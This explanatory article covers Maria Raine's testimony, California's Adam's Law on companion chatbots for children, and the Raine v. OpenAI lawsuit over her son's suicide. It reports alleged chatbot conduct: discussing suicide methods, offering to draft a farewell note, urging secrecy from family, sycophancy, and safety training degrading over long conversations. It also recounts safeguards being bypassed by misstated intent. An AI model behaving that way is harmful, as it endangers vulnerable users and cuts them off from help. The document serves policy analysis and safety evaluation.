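# Maria Raine's testimony and Adam's Law, California's rules on companion chatbots for children

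## Maria Raine's testimony in Sacramento, April 2026

Adam's Law is a California statute that sets safety rules for companion chatbots when children use them. California law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. A child is anyone under 18. The statute is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County who died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversation with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. The law began as Senate Bill 1119 (SB 1119), which had a matching bill in the Assembly, Assembly Bill 2023 (AB 2023). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 along with other bills on children's use of the internet, as Lecher reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). Most of its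 duties begin on 1 July 2027.

Adam's mother, Maria Raine, testified in Sacramento on 20 April 2026 in support of both bills. Much of what the law now requires corresponds to something in her testimony.

Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide or worried about someone else can call or text 988 to reach the Suicide & Crisis Lifeline.

### The news conference and the hearing

Raine spoke at a news conference with Senator Steve Padilla, who carried SB 1119, and Assemblymembers Buffy Wicks and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who carried AB 2023. Bauer-Kahan said the state would recall any other product that had killed a few children. Raine said that ChatGPT had known her son was suicidal and had a plan, and that "no alarm bells went off. Nothing happened. No one was notified." Wolffe reported both remarks in the Sacramento Bee article *She says ChatGPT is responsible for her son's death*.

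Raine testified before the Senate's committee on privacy, digital technologies and consumer protection the same day. She testified twice, on two different bills. Press accounts tend to treat the two appearances as one, but CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* (2026), a transcript of the hearing, records them separately.

Her first appearance was for SB 903, another of Padilla's bills, on the use of AI in psychotherapy. It would have barred AI systems from treating clients or drawing up treatment plans unless a licensed professional reviewed the work. Raine is a licensed clinical social worker, and she spoke largely as one. The committee's chair, Christopher Cabaldon, let her speak beyond the two minutes lead witnesses normally get, and said afterwards that nobody could tell such a story in that time. She made her best-known statements,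 about how often ChatGPT mentioned suicide and whether Adam would have been suicidal without it, in this testimony and not in her testimony on companion chatbots.

When the committee reached SB 1119, Maria Raine spoke as a parent and began by describing Adam. He had older siblings and a younger sister, and his mother described him as the one who held them together. He read a great deal, supported the Warriors basketball team, and had recently become enthusiastic about the martial arts jiu-jitsu and Muay Thai. He hoped to earn a biochemistry degree, go to medical school and become a psychiatrist. He had also asked ChatGPT whether a background in forensics might help him become an FBI agent.

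Adam started using ChatGPT in September 2024, at first for help with geometry, Spanish grammar, and California's driving laws, and to ask what various universities were known for and how hard they were to get into. His parents thought of it as a study tool. Within a few months, by his mother's account, it had become his closest companion. It was always available, always agreed with him, and claimed to know him better than anyone else did. After he died, his parents searched his phone for evidence of bullying or a prank gone wrong, and instead found thousands of conversations with ChatGPT. The app showed the newest ones first, so they read from his last weeks back to the homework questions.

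Raine attributed the change to ChatGPT's design. She said it was built to keep people engaged and responded to each dark idea by acknowledging it, justifying it, and inviting more conversation about it. She inferred the design from this pattern, which she had found in the chats. The family makes a related allegation about OpenAI's design choices in its lawsuit, and OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death.

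The committee was receptive, though business groups asked for tighter definitions. With Raine's permission, Padilla told his colleagues that she was holding a piece of Adam's baby blanket. Cabaldon said that he had thought about ending his own life as a teenager, after his mother died in a car accident. Back then he would have had to talk to a person, who would probably have tried to dissuade him. He said that if chatbots had existed then, he would probably not be alive. He doubted that the developers intended any harm, but thought the effect on children was real.

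### No alarm, 1,300 mentions, and a belief about cause

Raine made three claims relevant to what a law should do, and some can be checked much more fully than others.

Raine screens her own clients for suicide risk before every session, and when a client discloses a plan, she has what she called a legal and ethical duty to intervene. Adam told ChatGPT that he was suicidal and had a plan, but Raine said nobody raised an alarm by filing a report, calling emergency services or telling his parents. She knows firsthand that nobody told her, but she could not have learned from Adam's chats what, if anything, OpenAI's own systems registered.

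The comparison with a therapist is morally strong but weaker in practice, because a therapist usually knows who the client is and whom to call. OpenAI announced that parents would be able to link their accounts to their teenagers' accounts only after the Raines had sued, so it could not have sent a warning that way in April 2025. A duty to notify parents depends on such a link, and a teenager who is hiding something has a reason not to set one up.

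Her second claim was that ChatGPT mentioned suicide to Adam almost 1,300 times, about six times as often as he did. Senator Steve Padilla gave the exact figure as 1,275, and his office repeated it in a press release, *Nation’s Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature*. Her ratio implies a little over 200 mentions by Adam. His father, Matthew Raine, later put the number at 250 to 270 over seven months, against 1,300 for ChatGPT, as Darrow reported in *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son’s death*. On those numbers the ratio is nearer five to one.

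The difference between five and six hardly matters. The larger problem is that the total counts replies that urge someone to call a crisis line together with replies that treat suicide as a reasonable choice. Chatbots also tend to write more than their users, which would raise ChatGPT's total relative to the user's even in a conversation it handled well. The count does establish that suicide came up throughout these conversations and that ChatGPT itself mentioned it often, which makes it very hard to argue that the danger was too faint for software to detect. To judge whether ChatGPT pushed Adam towards suicide, one has to read the messages in order, noting who raised the subject and how the other replied.

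Raine's third claim was that ChatGPT had made Adam suicidal. "We believe that Adam would not have been suicidal in the first place" without it, she told the committee. In her testimony on SB 1119, she said more firmly that he had gone from a boy with some teenage angst to being suicidal because of his relationship with ChatGPT. This is the most serious of her claims and the hardest to test, because the chats record what Adam wrote to ChatGPT but cannot show how he would have felt in a year without it.

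She also argued, more narrowly, that Adam would be alive if a human had been on the other end of those chats. This claim is also about something that never happened, but it concerns the response to a crisis rather than its cause. A legislator can accept it, and vote for a duty to respond when a child is at risk, while remaining unsure what made the child suicidal. Padilla's summary to the committee had roughly the same focus. He said that when Adam became suicidal, ChatGPT offered validation and encouraged him to explore the thoughts. The case for limiting flattery, memory and hours of use depends much more on the idea that long companionship with a chatbot can itself do harm.

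### What the two bills proposed that week

Padilla called the bills "virtually identical". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026) are staff summaries of the bills, prepared for hearings on 21 April, the day after Raine testified. Both bills placed their duties on operators, meaning any person or company that makes a companion chatbot available to users in California.

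An operator would have had to assess the risks to children every year, reduce them, and publish a child safety policy. It would also have needed a crisis response protocol, documented steps for when a child may be at risk of suicide or self-harm. If a parent's account was linked to the child's, the protocol would have had to include warning the parent within 12 hours under SB 1119 or 24 hours under AB 2023.

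Other provisions addressed the slower process Raine had described. Unless a parent chose otherwise, the chatbot would delete its conversations with a child within 48 hours and send no notifications at night or during school hours. AB 2023 set default limits of one hour per conversation and two hours per day. Operators would have had to stop their chatbots from encouraging self-harm, discouraging a child who wanted to confide in an adult, claiming to be human or conscious, and being "excessively sycophantic". Outside auditors would check compliance, public prosecutors could seek civil penalties, and a child who suffered actual harm could sue.

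California already had a companion chatbot law, SB 243, which Padilla wrote and Newsom signed in October 2025. It requires operators to keep a protocol for suicidal users that includes referring them to a crisis line, and to remind users every three hours to take a break if they know those users are minors. It does not require anyone to tell a parent. The same month, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, objecting that it might amount to a total ban on chatbots for minors, and promised to work on a replacement. SB 1119 and AB 2023 resulted from that promise.

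After a hearing like Raine's, a bill still has many steps to go through before it becomes law. It has to pass both houses of the California legislature, the Senate and the Assembly. In the house where it starts, one or more policy committees first hear witnesses and vote on whether to send it on. The privacy committee heard SB 1119 on 20 April, and the Judiciary Committee heard it the next day. A bill that would cost the state money also goes to an appropriations committee, and then the full house votes.

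The second house then repeats the process. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary took up *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) on 16 June, and the Assembly's privacy committee followed on 1 July. Legislators keep amending bills throughout the process. They amended SB 1119 on 28 April and 25 June, so Raine had supported an early draft. If the second house amends a bill, the first must agree to the changes before the governor can sign or veto it.

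Because the two bills match, each house can start on its own copy at once. The Assembly had passed AB 2023 and sent it to the Senate by 27 May, according to Common Sense Media's *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 2023* (2026). Only one of the two bills has to reach the governor for the policy to become law.

### Megan Garcia and the family's other appeals

Before Raine, another bereaved mother had asked the California legislature for rules on chatbots. Megan Garcia, a lawyer from Florida, testified for SB 243 before the Assembly's privacy committee on 8 July 2025. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, took his own life at 14 after long involvement with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where people create and talk to fictional characters. Garcia said he had told the chatbot that he was considering suicide, and that it never referred him to a crisis line or broke character to tell him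 it was an AI. She said he might still be alive if a law like SB 243 had been in force. The advocacy group Transparency Coalition published her testimony in *Heartbreaking testimony in California Assembly for AI companion chatbot bill SB 243* (2025).

Garcia, another mother, sued Character.AI in 2024, alleging, among other things, that the company neither notified her nor offered help, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California lawmakers tackle potential dangers of AI chatbots* (2025). Raine later said much the same about OpenAI.

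The products were quite different, though. Adam had used the same general assistant that millions of people use for work and school, and he had not gone looking for a companion, at least not at first. Rules written only for services that advertise companionship would not have covered that assistant. A legislator who had heard only Garcia might reasonably have concluded that the trouble lay with role-play services, where a chatbot poses as a lover or a friend and stays in the part.

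The Raines sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. By August 2026 Maria Raine had also travelled to Albany to support New York bills that she said had passed unanimously. In an interview that month with the Bay Area television station KPIX, which Darrow reported, Matthew Raine called AI a good research tool but called AI companionship "a deception at its core". He said OpenAI had chosen to make the chatbot use first-person pronouns and imitate empathy, and could have chosen differently. Maria Raine advised parents not to let their children use the chatbot at all, but the bills would have let parents shut off access for children under 16 and otherwise left it available with restrictions.

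### How a homework tool can become a companion

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns to produce text from an enormous number of examples. During training, the program predicts the next token (roughly a word or part of one) in a passage. When it is wrong, the training procedure slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it. After a vast number of repetitions, it can produce text much like what people write. It answers users the same way, predicting one token at a time based on the conversation so far.

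A further round of training uses human feedback to make the program helpful. The Assembly committee's staff traced sycophancy to this stage. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's good. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so a program that learns from their preferences learns to agree. This does little damage in a conversation about Spanish grammar, but it is dangerous when a user writes that life is not worth living.

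Services such as Replika, Character.AI and Nomi openly sell companionship. They offer characters that can serve as friends, romantic partners or mentors, and that users can often customize. According to Government Technology, such apps differ from assistants like ChatGPT because their makers intend them to simulate an emotional connection.

That distinction describes how chatbots are marketed better than how people use them. The Assembly committee's staff pointed out that general assistants also write in the first person, use emotional language, recall earlier chats and can be highly sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that ChatGPT can "act like a friend". Users who want company do not have to install anything or change a setting. They can ask about geometry in the afternoon and confide in the same chatbot at night, and its answers will have the same patient tone.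 The two uses look identical to an onlooker, which partly explains how attentive parents, one of them a therapist, could miss the change.

The staff also said that these conversations give people comfort, constant availability, and freedom from the fear of being judged. Research they quoted suggests that users often know, when they stop to think, that they are not talking to a person, but still find the exchange meaningful. If that is right, periodic reminders that the chatbot is an AI, which SB 243 already requires for minors, may do less than their supporters hope, because a teenager can know this and stay attached.

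Estimates of how many teenagers use companion chatbots vary. The Assembly committee relied on a February 2025 report by Minnesota's attorney general, which put the share at roughly half, with 24% using them at least weekly and 11% daily. Common Sense Media's *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* cited the organisation's own research, in which nearly three-quarters of teenagers had used AI companions and over half used them regularly. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, sponsored AB 1064 and backed the 2026 bills, so it had an interest in the results, though that alone is no reason to think its figures are wrong.

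Some of the difference may be due to definitions. A teenager who asks ChatGPT for advice about a friend might or might not call that using a companion, and "regularly" could mean several things. Neither set of figures separates teenagers who tried a chatbot out of curiosity from those who confide in one. Even by the lower estimate, about one teenager in nine talks to a companion chatbot every day.

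The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which supported the bills, wrote to legislators that more than half of students had used chatbots for help with homework. Adam also started using ChatGPT for homework, and his parents learned only after his death that he had come to use it for anything else.

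## How ChatGPT's safeguards are said to have failed Adam Raine

Adam's parents learned what he had been telling ChatGPT when they read his phone after he died. OpenAI's software had processed the messages as he wrote them, and the family's lawsuit is largely about what it should have done with them. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), filed on 26 August 2025, describes several safeguards (training, filters or product features meant to stop a chatbot from harming its user) and alleges that each one failed. A later filing, *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, focuses more on changes that OpenAI made to ChatGPT's instructions. In its formal answer in November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it.

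### Common ground

Both sides agree that Adam told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts and that ChatGPT repeatedly suggested he seek help, but the conversations continued. OpenAI did not yet have a way to warn his parents. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the day the family sued, OpenAI said it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

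OpenAI objects that the complaint quotes the chats selectively, an objection to their context rather than their authenticity. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. A December update added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

The full conversations were not public as of December 2025, according to the Washington Post (quoted in Currier, 2025), so outsiders have had to rely heavily on the two sides. The family's lawyers gave the Post an analysis of Adam's ChatGPT account, and OpenAI's figures come from its own reading of the transcripts. Each side has a reason to count in its own favour, so the points on which they roughly agree deserve the most weight.

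### Training to refuse, and instructions to keep talking

Some of ChatGPT's safeguards are trained into the model. Developers show it examples of good and bad answers, which makes good answers more likely. OpenAI says that since early 2023 it has trained its models not to give instructions for self-harm, to respond with empathy and to steer users towards help. A separate filter is supposed to block replies that go against this training, with stronger protection for minors.

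The Raines allege that from January 2025 ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with Adam in detail, sometimes adding a crisis line and then continuing when he asked for more. They also allege that it offered to help him write a farewell note. According to OpenAI's own description of the training, ChatGPT should have refused the requests for methods. However, training only changes how likely a reply is and cannot rule out a harmful one.

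The family blames the failure on a contradiction in the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rulebook for how its models should behave. According to the original complaint, the rules required ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm and provide crisis resources, but also to "assume best intentions" and not ask users what they meant. The lawyers blame a rushed launch, alleging that OpenAI brought forward the release of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and compressed months of planned safety tests into a week.

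The amended complaint alleges that OpenAI weakened ChatGPT's safeguards deliberately. When ChatGPT came out in 2022, it allegedly refused outright to discuss self-harm. On 8 May 2024, OpenAI replaced that rule with an instruction to give users space to feel heard and never "change or quit the conversation". On 12 February 2025, it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of "disallowed content" and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations".

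OpenAI, however, dates the empathetic approach to early 2023, more than a year before the alleged change in May 2024. Both accounts could be right if the company trained the behaviour first and wrote it into the rules later. Adam began using ChatGPT regularly only in September 2024, so his chats cannot show how the older rule would have worked for him.

The February change came in the middle of Adam's use of ChatGPT. The family alleges that his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and that messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. But the family also says the detailed talk of methods began by January, before the change. A child in worsening distress might have written more under any set of rules, so the timing at best suggests that the change had an effect.

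There is a respectable case for keeping a suicidal person talking, since a flat refusal may be the only response they get when they first disclose their thoughts. OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT can give people a supportive space and guide them towards friends, family or a professional. That defence depends on ChatGPT guiding people to that help. The Raines allege that when Adam wrote that he wanted someone in the family to find out and stop him, ChatGPT urged him to keep it between the two of them. If the transcripts support that in context, the conversation was leading him away from the people who could have helped.

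The family says the instruction to assume good intentions made ChatGPT treat each new request as innocent, despite Adam's earlier messages. That assumption is reasonable for many people who ask about suicide, such as students, novelists and worried friends, but not for a user whose earlier messages have already shown that they are at risk.

The instruction to assume innocence may explain some of the replies. It does not explain the one on the last night when, by the family's own account, ChatGPT told Adam that it understood what he was asking. The instruction also cannot have overridden every safeguard, as the complaint alleges it did, if ChatGPT was still suggesting helplines.

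OpenAI has since described its remedy in terms similar to the family's criticism. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says the company now trains the model to infer harmful intent from earlier context, because a request that looks ordinary on its own can mean something else after signs of distress.

### Scores that stopped nothing

The Raines allege that OpenAI used a classifier, a program that scores content, to check every message and image Adam sent for signs of self-harm. It flagged 377 of his messages, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. They say nothing ended the conversations or brought in a human.

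The complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems registered these figures at the time. If so, they are the most damaging figures in the case, because they would show that the company's software had detected a crisis. But the filing refers to OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that outside developers can also run, so someone could have produced similar scores afterwards. That would show only that the software could have detected a crisis. OpenAI's internal records ought to settle when the scores were produced.

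Someone has to decide how high a score must be before the software acts, and what the software then does. A cut-off of 90% would have flagged 23 of Adam's messages, and a cut-off of 50% would have flagged 181. Lower cut-offs catch more people in danger but also raise more false alarms. OpenAI reports more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If a classifier wrongly flagged one user in 10,000 each week, that would be about 90,000 people.

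The family's lawyers emphasize OpenAI's claim that the tool can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. But accuracy is a poor measure of how well a classifier detects something rare. If one message in a thousand concerned self-harm, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

The lawyers' better argument is about the pattern of flagged messages. One might be a song lyric or a bad joke, but 20 a week from the same account, rising for months, are much harder to explain away. The lawyers say OpenAI could analyse whole conversations as well as single messages. A rule triggered by repeated flags could have detected Adam's case without acting on most one-off remarks.

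The family says the software that scored images for self-harm correctly recognised injuries in photographs Adam sent in March and early April, but gave a score of 0% to the last photograph he uploaded, which bore directly on his plan. A program that judges each image separately can miss a risk that is obvious from months of messages.

OpenAI conceded in August 2025 that its systems had sometimes failed to block content they should have, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity. The company said it was adjusting the thresholds for blocking. This was a general admission that did not specifically concern Adam, and better thresholds alone would not have alerted his parents.

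The complaint also compares how ChatGPT handled suicide with how it handled copyright. ChatGPT would refuse to reproduce a copyrighted book, and it turned down Adam's request for a picture of a public figure, so OpenAI knew how to make it decline. The comparison works well for requests about suicide methods, which a chatbot can refuse in much the same way, but less well when a child says he feels hopeless, because ending that conversation is also risky.

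### Memory, flattery and reliance

The Raines attribute Adam's heavy reliance on ChatGPT partly to GPT-4o's persistent memory, which let it use earlier conversations in later ones. OpenAI switched the feature on by default, and Adam left it on. They say the feature stored his values, beliefs and tastes, and shaped replies that made ChatGPT seem to understand him better than any person could. When Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT allegedly replied that his brother had met only the version of Adam that Adam let him see.

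They say that by March 2025 he was using ChatGPT for an average of 3.7 hours a day, often past two in the morning, and that two-thirds of his conversations touched on mental health. At the peak, he and ChatGPT exchanged more than 650 messages in a day. These numbers are good evidence that he relied on it heavily, but they don't show how much was due to its memory, its constant availability, or whatever was making him unhappy.

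As evidence of flattery, the complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI was describing an update that it released on 25 April 2025, two weeks after Adam died, and soon withdrew. The version he used may well have had the same tendency, but the evidence for that has to come from his chats.

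In its report on GPT-4o, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes, OpenAI had already described early testers using language that suggested a bond with the model. It called the examples apparently benign and said longer-term effects needed more study. In August 2025, four months after Adam's death, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had on rare occasions failed to recognise signs of emotional dependency, and it added reminders to take a break during long sessions.

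OpenAI denies the motive the family attributes to it. In its August statement, the company said it does not aim to hold people's attention or measure success by time spent. However, a chatbot can foster dependence without anyone intending it, and OpenAI's internal documents could show what the company measured.

Adam's family blames ChatGPT's memory for deepening his attachment to the chatbot. They also blame ChatGPT for failing to act on what it had stored, which allegedly included Adam's age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline". Both can be true, since software can use stored details to sound intimate without using them for safety. But removing memory would then have removed a possible warning as well as a source of attachment.

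OpenAI tries to separate the two in a later design. Since 2026, a specially trained model has written short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps these summaries for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy.

### Referrals, earlier risk and the terms of use

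OpenAI's formal answer relies heavily on the help that ChatGPT offered. It says the chatbot directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times", Insurance Journal (2025) reported. An analysis by the family's lawyers counted 74 warnings against suicide, according to Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*, which summarised the Washington Post's report. The two totals may not conflict, because OpenAI's includes suggestions to talk to someone he trusted and the lawyers may have counted more narrowly.

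By either count, the training had some effect, but only a partial one. Even if each of about 100 referrals answered a different one of the 377 flagged messages, more than 270 would have received none. The real overlap is unknown, and even if every reply had included a referral, a teenager who had seen it dozens of times might have begun to ignore it. What ChatGPT did after giving a referral matters more, because a crisis line followed by the information the user asked for is a much weaker safeguard than a crisis line and a refusal.

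The company also says Adam told ChatGPT that he had had significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. OpenAI says that in his last weeks he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and that they had ignored him. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was trying to find fault in everyone else.

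Adam's statements about other people are evidence of how things seemed to him, but they do not establish what those people saw or understood. They also help OpenAI less than they might appear to, because if he had been trying to tell people and felt ignored, any reply that discouraged him from trying again did more damage.

In its answer, OpenAI also attributes the harm, at least in part, to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. Under its terms of use, users may not ask for advice about self-harm and must not rely on the output as their sole source of truth, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The family's side accepts that ChatGPT sometimes suggested a helpline and that Adam got past this by misstating why he was asking, NDTV reported. Edelson replied that Adam had used ChatGPT exactly as OpenAI programmed it to work. His colleague J. Eli Wade-Scott told PolitiFact that it was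 disingenuous to shift the liability.

This is the weakest part of OpenAI's reply on the facts, whatever its legal force. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to respond to suicidal users, so it had foreseen that such users would write to the chatbot. The terms also could not have alerted parents who thought ChatGPT was a homework helper. Adam's father, Matthew Raine (2025), told US senators in written answers that he and his wife had thought this.

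### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

OpenAI said in an August 2025 statement that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT correctly offers a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later gives an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI did not say that this had happened to Adam, but the example closely resembles what his parents allege.

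OpenAI did not give a cause, but the way language models work suggests some possible ones. A model predicts its next words from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. At the start, there is little text to outweigh its safety training. After several hundred messages in an intimate, agreeable tone, the model is most likely to continue in that tone and less likely to switch suddenly to crisis advice. One bad reply also makes another more likely, because it becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next one. Models can also process only a limited amount of text at once, so an early disclosure may eventually fall outside that limit.

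Developers can miss these failures if they test with single questions. The family's lawyers found an example in the system card for GPT-5, a technical report that OpenAI published in August 2025. By their reading, OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o with one harmful question at a time, and the model scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions. When OpenAI later tested it on dialogues with several rounds of messages, the score fell to 73.5%, meaning it failed about one time in four.

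The drop is large, but the length of the dialogue may not explain all of it. Requests in a dialogue can also be less direct, which makes them harder to recognise. To isolate the effect of length, a tester would have to give the model the same final request with and without a long conversation before it. Even so, a perfect score on single questions was a poor guide to how GPT-4o would behave in a real exchange.

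Independent work from the same period had the same limitation. In research led by the RAND research institute, Ryan McBain and his co-authors worked with psychiatrists and clinical psychologists to write 30 questions about suicide and rank them by risk. They put the questions to three chatbots, which regularly refused the six riskiest. McBain told Fortune (2025) that he was "relatively pleasantly surprised". The answers varied more when a high-risk question was slightly indirect. Adam's conversations lasted for months, and a test of isolated questions cannot show how the same chatbots would have responded by the end of them.

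OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 gave 39 to 52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o and was more than 95% reliable in longer and more difficult conversations, according to The Decoder. In February 2026, OpenAI said it had developed further tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

In May, OpenAI reported results from tests of how often the model gave the intended safe response in conversations written to imitate high-risk situations, where the danger became clear only gradually. It said safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% in tests using a single long conversation. When the warning signs were spread over separate conversations, safe responses improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model.

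The company did not publish the starting rates, but the first can have been no higher than about 67%, because a success rate that rises by half cannot end above 100%. If OpenAI meant a rise of 50 percentage points, the first rate was at most 50%. Either way, the model gave an unsafe or otherwise unintended response in at least a third of these cases before the update.

That seems inconsistent with the earlier figure of 95%. The most likely reason is that OpenAI designed the 2026 tests to be especially hard, so the two figures measure different things. Any single reliability figure can mislead, because the result depends so much on which conversations the tester chooses. The model has probably improved, but a percentage gain doesn't show how often the current version still fails.

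### Whether ChatGPT made Adam suicidal

Maria Raine's larger claim is that Adam would not have been suicidal without ChatGPT. Her husband, Matthew Raine (2025), made a similar argument to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025. In *Written Testimony*, he said Adam was optimistic about his future until his final weeks, and that ChatGPT had "radically shifted his behavior and thinking in a matter of months".

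OpenAI's claim that Adam had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT is the most direct challenge to this. If he had them for years beforehand, ChatGPT cannot have been their original cause, although it could still have made them worse. OpenAI's claim rests on what Adam told ChatGPT about his past, while his parents' account rests on how he seemed to them. Teenagers often hide this kind of distress, so both accounts could be honest.

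The order of events in the family's chronology cannot single out one cause, because much in Adam's life was changing at once. In late autumn 2024 he wrote to ChatGPT about loneliness, anxiety and feeling numb after the deaths of his grandmother and his dog. He raised suicide in December, about three months after he began using it regularly. The Oman Observer reported that he took up ChatGPT for schoolwork around the time he became able to set his own schedule, and that he often slept late into the day. He had suffered some setbacks, but his grades improved and he went to the gym with his brother almost every night.

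The message counts don't show how often the safeguards failed, because they mix helpful replies with harmful ones. The counts come from the complaint, which lists 213 mentions of suicide by Adam. Maria Raine's ratio of six mentions by ChatGPT to each one by Adam is based on that figure.

The tenfold rise in messages about self-harm is also hard to interpret. Over roughly the same months, Adam's total use rose by around the same factor, from a few dozen chats a day to more than 300. If the lawyers counted both in comparable units, the share of his messages that concerned self-harm may have barely changed, though he was certainly writing about it far more often. ChatGPT may have been making him worse, or he may have been getting worse and turning to it more, and quite possibly each contributed to the other.

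A full transcript can show whether ChatGPT supplied information that Adam then used, and whether it talked him out of seeking help when he wanted to. Proof of either would be strong evidence that ChatGPT contributed to his death, whatever first made him suicidal. The family's case is considerably stronger on these points than on the origin of his suicidal thoughts, which a transcript is much less able to show.

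Other deaths show that Adam's was not an isolated case, but they have a similar weakness as evidence that a chatbot was the cause. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old whose parents knew about her anxiety and poor sleep but not how much she was confiding in the chatbot. Such cases come to light because someone died and a relative found the chats. People who call a friend because a chatbot persuaded them to seldom make the news, so the known cases cannot show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

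Sam Altman has estimated that 1,500 people a week may talk to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves, a figure Raine cited to the senators. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused these deaths, because with hundreds of millions of users, many suicides would follow conversations with it even if it had no effect on anyone. It does show how many chances there may be to intervene.

To find out whether chatbots make people suicidal, researchers need to compare users with similar people who do not use them. In a one-time survey, heavy users might report more suicidal thoughts only because lonely and depressed teenagers seek out chatbots. A better study would measure suicidal thoughts, depression and loneliness before teenagers started using chatbots, then follow both users and non-users for months. It would also need to distinguish uses such as Adam's homework questions in September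 from his confiding in March.

In April 2026, staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee told legislators that the full effects of people, especially children, replacing human connection with chatbots were unknown. The staff cited studies suggesting that companion chatbots are addictive, which is more relevant to reliance than to suicide. OpenAI's records could help answer part of the question because they show what users wrote before and after particular kinds of reply, but they don't cover similar teenagers who never opened an account.

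## How the bill became law, and who changed it

In 2025 the California Legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots. On 13 October Governor Newsom signed the milder one, SB 243, and vetoed the stricter one, AB 1064. Eleven months later he signed Adam's Law, SB 1119, which builds on both.

### SB 243 and the veto of AB 1064

Under SB 243, operators may not let a companion chatbot talk to anyone unless they have a protocol for keeping suicide and self-harm content out of its replies. Operators must publish details of that protocol. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, they must make clear that it is an AI. From 1 July 2027, they must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they issued. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

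SB 243 adds three duties when an operator knows that a user is a minor. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. An operator that never learns a 13-year-old's age therefore has only the duties toward that child that it has toward an adult.

Common Sense Media, Tech Oversight California and the state's pediatricians' association withdrew their support for SB 243 in the last days of the session, before it passed, Wolffe reported in *Following teen suicides, companion chatbots will need to refer CA users*. Critics said industry had watered the bill down, and Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project called the 2027 start for reporting "an unacceptably long wait". TechNet, a technology trade association, later told legislators that early versions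 had required outside audits and that the Legislature removed them after hearing from industry. Business groups still opposed the bill.

Adam Raine's parents had wanted Newsom to sign AB 1064 instead. It would have barred operators from offering children any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of conduct such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit conversation. Newsom vetoed the bill, writing that restrictions this broad could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots, and that adolescents need to learn to use AI safely.

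His objection has some merit. Training cannot rule out a harmful reply, so a cautious lawyer could hardly have assured an operator that its chatbot was incapable of giving one. The Computer & Communications Industry Association had warned that the bill would "strongly disincentivize companies" from serving minors at all.

Newsom also made the decision under pressure. Gizmodo cited an SFGate report that he vetoed the bill amid "a massive lobbying push from tech companies". OpenAI's lobbyists were among those who fought it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Both the lobbying and the argument favored a veto, so the veto alone cannot show which persuaded him. He promised to work on a new bill the following year, and its authors knew that it would have to leave teenagers with access to chatbots.

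### The ballot measure that OpenAI and Common Sense Media shared

Californians can also pass laws directly by voting on measures whose backers have collected enough signatures. After the veto, OpenAI and Common Sense Media each proposed a measure on children and AI. On 9 January 2026 they merged the two into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said that it had written the merged measure and that OpenAI would support it.

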